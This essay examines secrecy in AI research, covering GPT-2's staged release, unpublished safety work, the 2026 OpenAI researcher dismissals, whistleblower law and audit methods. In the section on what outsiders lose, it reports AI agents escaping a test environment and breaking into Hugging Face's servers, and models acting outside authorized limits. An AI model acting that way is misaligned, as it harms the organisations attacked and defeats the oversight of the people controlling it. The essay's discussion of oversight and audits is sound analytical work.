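On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but released only a version about a twelfth that size. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on November 5.

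In August, two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own full-size model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI's decision therefore kept such a model from the public for about six months, although OpenAI waited nearly nine months to release its own.

OpenAI used the delay to study misuse with outside researchers and to build a detector that recognized about 95% of the text generated by the full model. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A single release can't show whether this was because the delay worked, the danger had been small, or spammers had cheaper methods.

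Many researchers criticized OpenAI at the time. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite one critic who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. They argue that people who disagree about such cases often share the same values but have different beliefs about three things:

- **Risks:** how likely misuse is, compared with the danger that a few wealthy groups or countries gain too much control.
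- **Effectiveness:** whether someone else will soon release the same thing, and whether defenders can use the delay.
- **Future needs:** whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon, which would make it useful to practice restraint early.

The release from Brown partly supports the critics on effectiveness, since two people with a modest budget cut the delay by a third. The argument about future needs is stronger, because OpenAI had described its decision as an experiment, and a developer can learn from a rehearsal even if the model turns out to be fairly harmless.

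Whittlestone and Ovadya also point out that a developer can choose what to release, when, and to whom. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, and Meta limited who could get LLaMA, though the model leaked within about a week. Researchers made such choices long before anyone worried about misuse, and few routinely published everything another group would need to run their systems.

### What outsiders lose

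The main objection to secrecy is that outsiders cannot check a company's claims. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for logs of such incidents. In replies that his office later published, Casar told both companies that they had failed to release the logs. He added that Anthropic had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized limits in the past year. OpenAI had referred him to its own reports and to assessments by two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research.

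The companies may have good reasons to withhold raw logs, which can contain security details or customers' data. But without the logs, Casar could not tell whether the published accounts had left anything out.

A case from cryptography shows how long such doubts can last. In 1974, while designing an encryption standard for the US government, IBM's researchers discovered a way to attack ciphers that is now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the design against it but kept the attack secret at the request of the National Security Agency, because it would have worked on many other ciphers. For years, outsiders suspected that the unexplained parts of the design concealed a weakness. Around 1990, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack after discovering it independently, and other researchers could see that the design resisted it well. Secrecy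 may have protected other ciphers for about 16 years, but academics had to repeat the discovery, and many people distrusted a design that was sound in this respect.

Secrecy can also concentrate power. If only a few companies know how to build the strongest models, they alone decide what those models are for and who may use them. To reduce this danger, Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest established procedures for deciding what to withhold, so that a lab cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep an advance to itself. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposes keeping a record of papers that reviewers reject as too risky, with figures on their subjects and their authors' institutions. Outsiders could then at least see how often such rejections happen and whom they affect.

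Publication alone would not spread power very far. The groups that tried to copy GPT-3 had OpenAI's paper but lacked chips. Openness helps most where many people can act on what they learn, for example by checking a claim or fixing a security flaw.

### Safety research that companies do not publish

Secrecy is hardest to justify for safety research, because the usual arguments for secrecy often favor openness there. If a lab finds a better way to stop models from deceiving their users, everyone benefits when competitors adopt it.

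*On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) collects evidence that labs leave some of their safety research unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that year that most of the company's safety work "isn't published", but Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) was published. Both may be right, since French-Owen had mainly seen work on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and attempts to make weapons. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher there said it was much harder to publish work on a problem without a solution.

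Two Anthropic researchers, one asked in 2023 and the other in 2025, described a freer system in which teams could generally publish but weighed the usefulness of a result against the effort of writing it up. The researcher asked in 2023 said Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though not everything was published.

This is good evidence that some safety research stays inside companies, but weak evidence about how much or why. It comes from a few people, several of them anonymous, and nobody has compared a lab's internal results with its publications. *On closed-door AI safety research* itself attributes most of the unpublished work to ordinary causes, such as lack of time and results too minor for a paper.

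Some of the reasons for withholding are legitimate:

- Instructions for getting around a released model's safeguards would help people misuse it.
- A method for understanding a model may also show how to make it more capable.
- Early results may cause a false alarm, and people may then pay less attention to a real one.
- Future models will learn from whatever is online. Some researchers worry that a model trained on many descriptions of AI systems deceiving people could become more likely to do so.

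Other reasons for secrecy mainly serve the company. It may want to be known as the only safe lab, or to have a head start when regulation becomes stricter. It may also withhold a safety method it considers too expensive to use, since critics would ask why it wasn't using it.

Evidence of such motives is clearer in the self-driving car industry. In a 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues found that people in the industry regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. "The data is the new gold," one of them said. AI companies might behave similarly, but safety knowledge is more valuable to carmakers because customers and regulators have put more pressure on them to prove that their products are safe.

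Companies can share some findings with each other without publishing them. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The public description does not mention methods for making models safer. Sharing such methods only among members would leave out university researchers and smaller developers.

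### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI-safety organization (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

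Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang and gave their handling of information as the reason. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI has not publicly described what any of them did wrong.

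OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

The researchers published their reply on October 8 as a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They give a separate account for each person:

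- Korbak tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation. He added on social media that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to act. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. She said OpenAI had cited this access as the reason for her dismissal.
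- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice dangerous behavior. He says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

They also deny leaking information for The Information's September 1 article about OpenAI's Astra model, which they say damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. In the letter, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise of lasting access for outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for staff who work with outside safety groups.

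OpenAI answered the next day, claiming to have found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

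More details came out later in October, but they have not settled the matter. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with disappearing messages between them and Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. Constantin notes that all three deny passing company secrets to outsiders.

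The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side, because people who want to hide a leak use them, but so do many people who value privacy. If the messages are gone, OpenAI may be unable to prove what they contained, and the researchers may be unable to prove they were harmless.

Much of the dispute seems to be about permission. Korbak could hardly have helped METR investigate without telling it things the public did not know, and METR has its own strict rules for protecting such information. Balesni acknowledges sharing edited documents. Whether either broke OpenAI's rules depends on what the company had authorized, and the researchers say the rules were unclear. The public has seen neither the relevant policies nor the evidence, so only OpenAI's investigators and the researchers know enough to judge.

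The dismissals may also lead employees who were not involved to avoid outside evaluators altogether if they don't know which conversations OpenAI objected to. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining its rules, even if it had good reasons to keep the details of the three personnel cases private.

On October 29, Casar and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the firing of researchers they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to explain by November 13 what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. But the researchers mostly defend themselves by saying they were doing their jobs, rather than by claiming to be whistleblowers.

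### How the law separates a leak from whistleblowing

US law has no general exception for leaks that serve the public interest. Whether the law protects an employee usually depends on whom they tell, what they reveal and why.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity from claims under federal and state trade-secret law when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets included in a court filing under seal. It doesn't excuse breaking into a computer to get the information. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, and an employer that fails to do so cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the act.

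The SEC, the US securities regulator, also forbids anyone to use the threat of an NDA to stop people from reporting possible securities violations. The rule covers private companies too, and in 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. An AI researcher could rely on the rule if their company had misled investors about a model's safety, but the rule would not cover a danger that involved no securities violation.

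In June 2024, soon after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, a group of current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the signatories also thought companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts.

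California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report violations of the act, and they may also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

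Employees can take these reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The more general protection for other California employees covers only reports of suspected violations of law.

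| Recipient | What an employee may reveal | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal investigator | Suspected violations of law; for safety staff, catastrophic dangers too | California law, including SB 53 |
| Own lawyer, in confidence | Trade secrets needed to report a suspected violation | Defend Trade Secrets Act |
| Government official, in confidence | The same | Defend Trade Secrets Act |
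| SEC staff | Possible securities violations | SEC rule |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | For safety staff, catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | SB 53 |
| Outside evaluator | What the company has authorized | None of these laws protects more |
| Journalist or the public | Opinions and information that is not confidential | None of these laws protects the release of technical secrets |

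The same document can be a protected report or a leak, depending on who receives it. Suppose a safety researcher finds that a company has hidden a test in which its model helped plan an attack on a power grid. The researcher could take the result to California's attorney general. Sending it to a newspaper could get them fired and sued, even if the article did more than the report to make the company act.

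The table also shows why these laws might not decide the OpenAI dispute. METR and Redwood Research are not government authorities, so sharing information with them was protected only as far as OpenAI had allowed it. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for raising safety concerns inside the company, which OpenAI denies.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect AI staff throughout the United States who report security flaws and other dangers to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill with senators from both parties on May 15, 2025. His office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that restrictive NDAs and severance agreements discourage employees from going to the government. According to LegisLetter's *S.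 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

The bill was still in a Senate committee in the summer of 2026, more than a year after its introduction. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, judge that it already meets most requirements of strong whistleblower law. But they warn that it could leave out evaluators contracted to test companies' models and employees who report violations of state AI laws. Evaluators may be the outsiders who know most about unreleased models, and they risk losing future access if they speak up. A broader draft bill from Representative Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would also forbid retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

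### Showing secrets to outsiders without publishing them

Whistleblowing is a last resort, because it depends on somebody being willing to risk their career. Companies can instead let selected outsiders examine confidential material under an NDA and publish their conclusions. METR has done this at Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers still have to trust the evaluator, but they no longer depend only on a company with an interest in the answer.

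The value of such a review depends heavily on who chooses the evidence. Suppose 1% of a model's test runs contain serious misbehavior. If an auditor picks n runs at random, the chance of finding at least one bad run is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

That is about 63% for 100 runs and 95% for 300. If the company picks the runs, even 10,000 clean ones prove very little. An auditor therefore needs access to all the logs and some assurance that nobody has deleted any.

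A company can provide part of that assurance by publishing a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. If the company first adds random characters to the file, outsiders cannot feasibly work out its contents from the hash. An auditor who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and see whether anyone has changed the file. This check would not reveal a log that the company had left out of the file from the start.

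*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that auditors could inspect a lab's unpublished safety research under an NDA and certify that the lab shares enough of its important results. Such audits could also provide the first real measure of how much research the labs withhold and why.

A company can also give outside evaluators continuous access. According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman publicly committed on September 12 to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to OpenAI. Evaluators with such access could notice problems the company had not thought to mention. But they would also talk to staff every day, so both sides would need clear rules about what they could discuss.

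Federal law may also come to cover outside audits. The draft bill from Representative Obernolte's office has a section on audits and assessments by independent verification organizations.

A company that hires its own auditor may be able to replace one whose findings it dislikes. Congress faced a similar problem after Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts from investors, collapsed in 2001. In 2002, Congress made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor, and set up a board to inspect audit firms.
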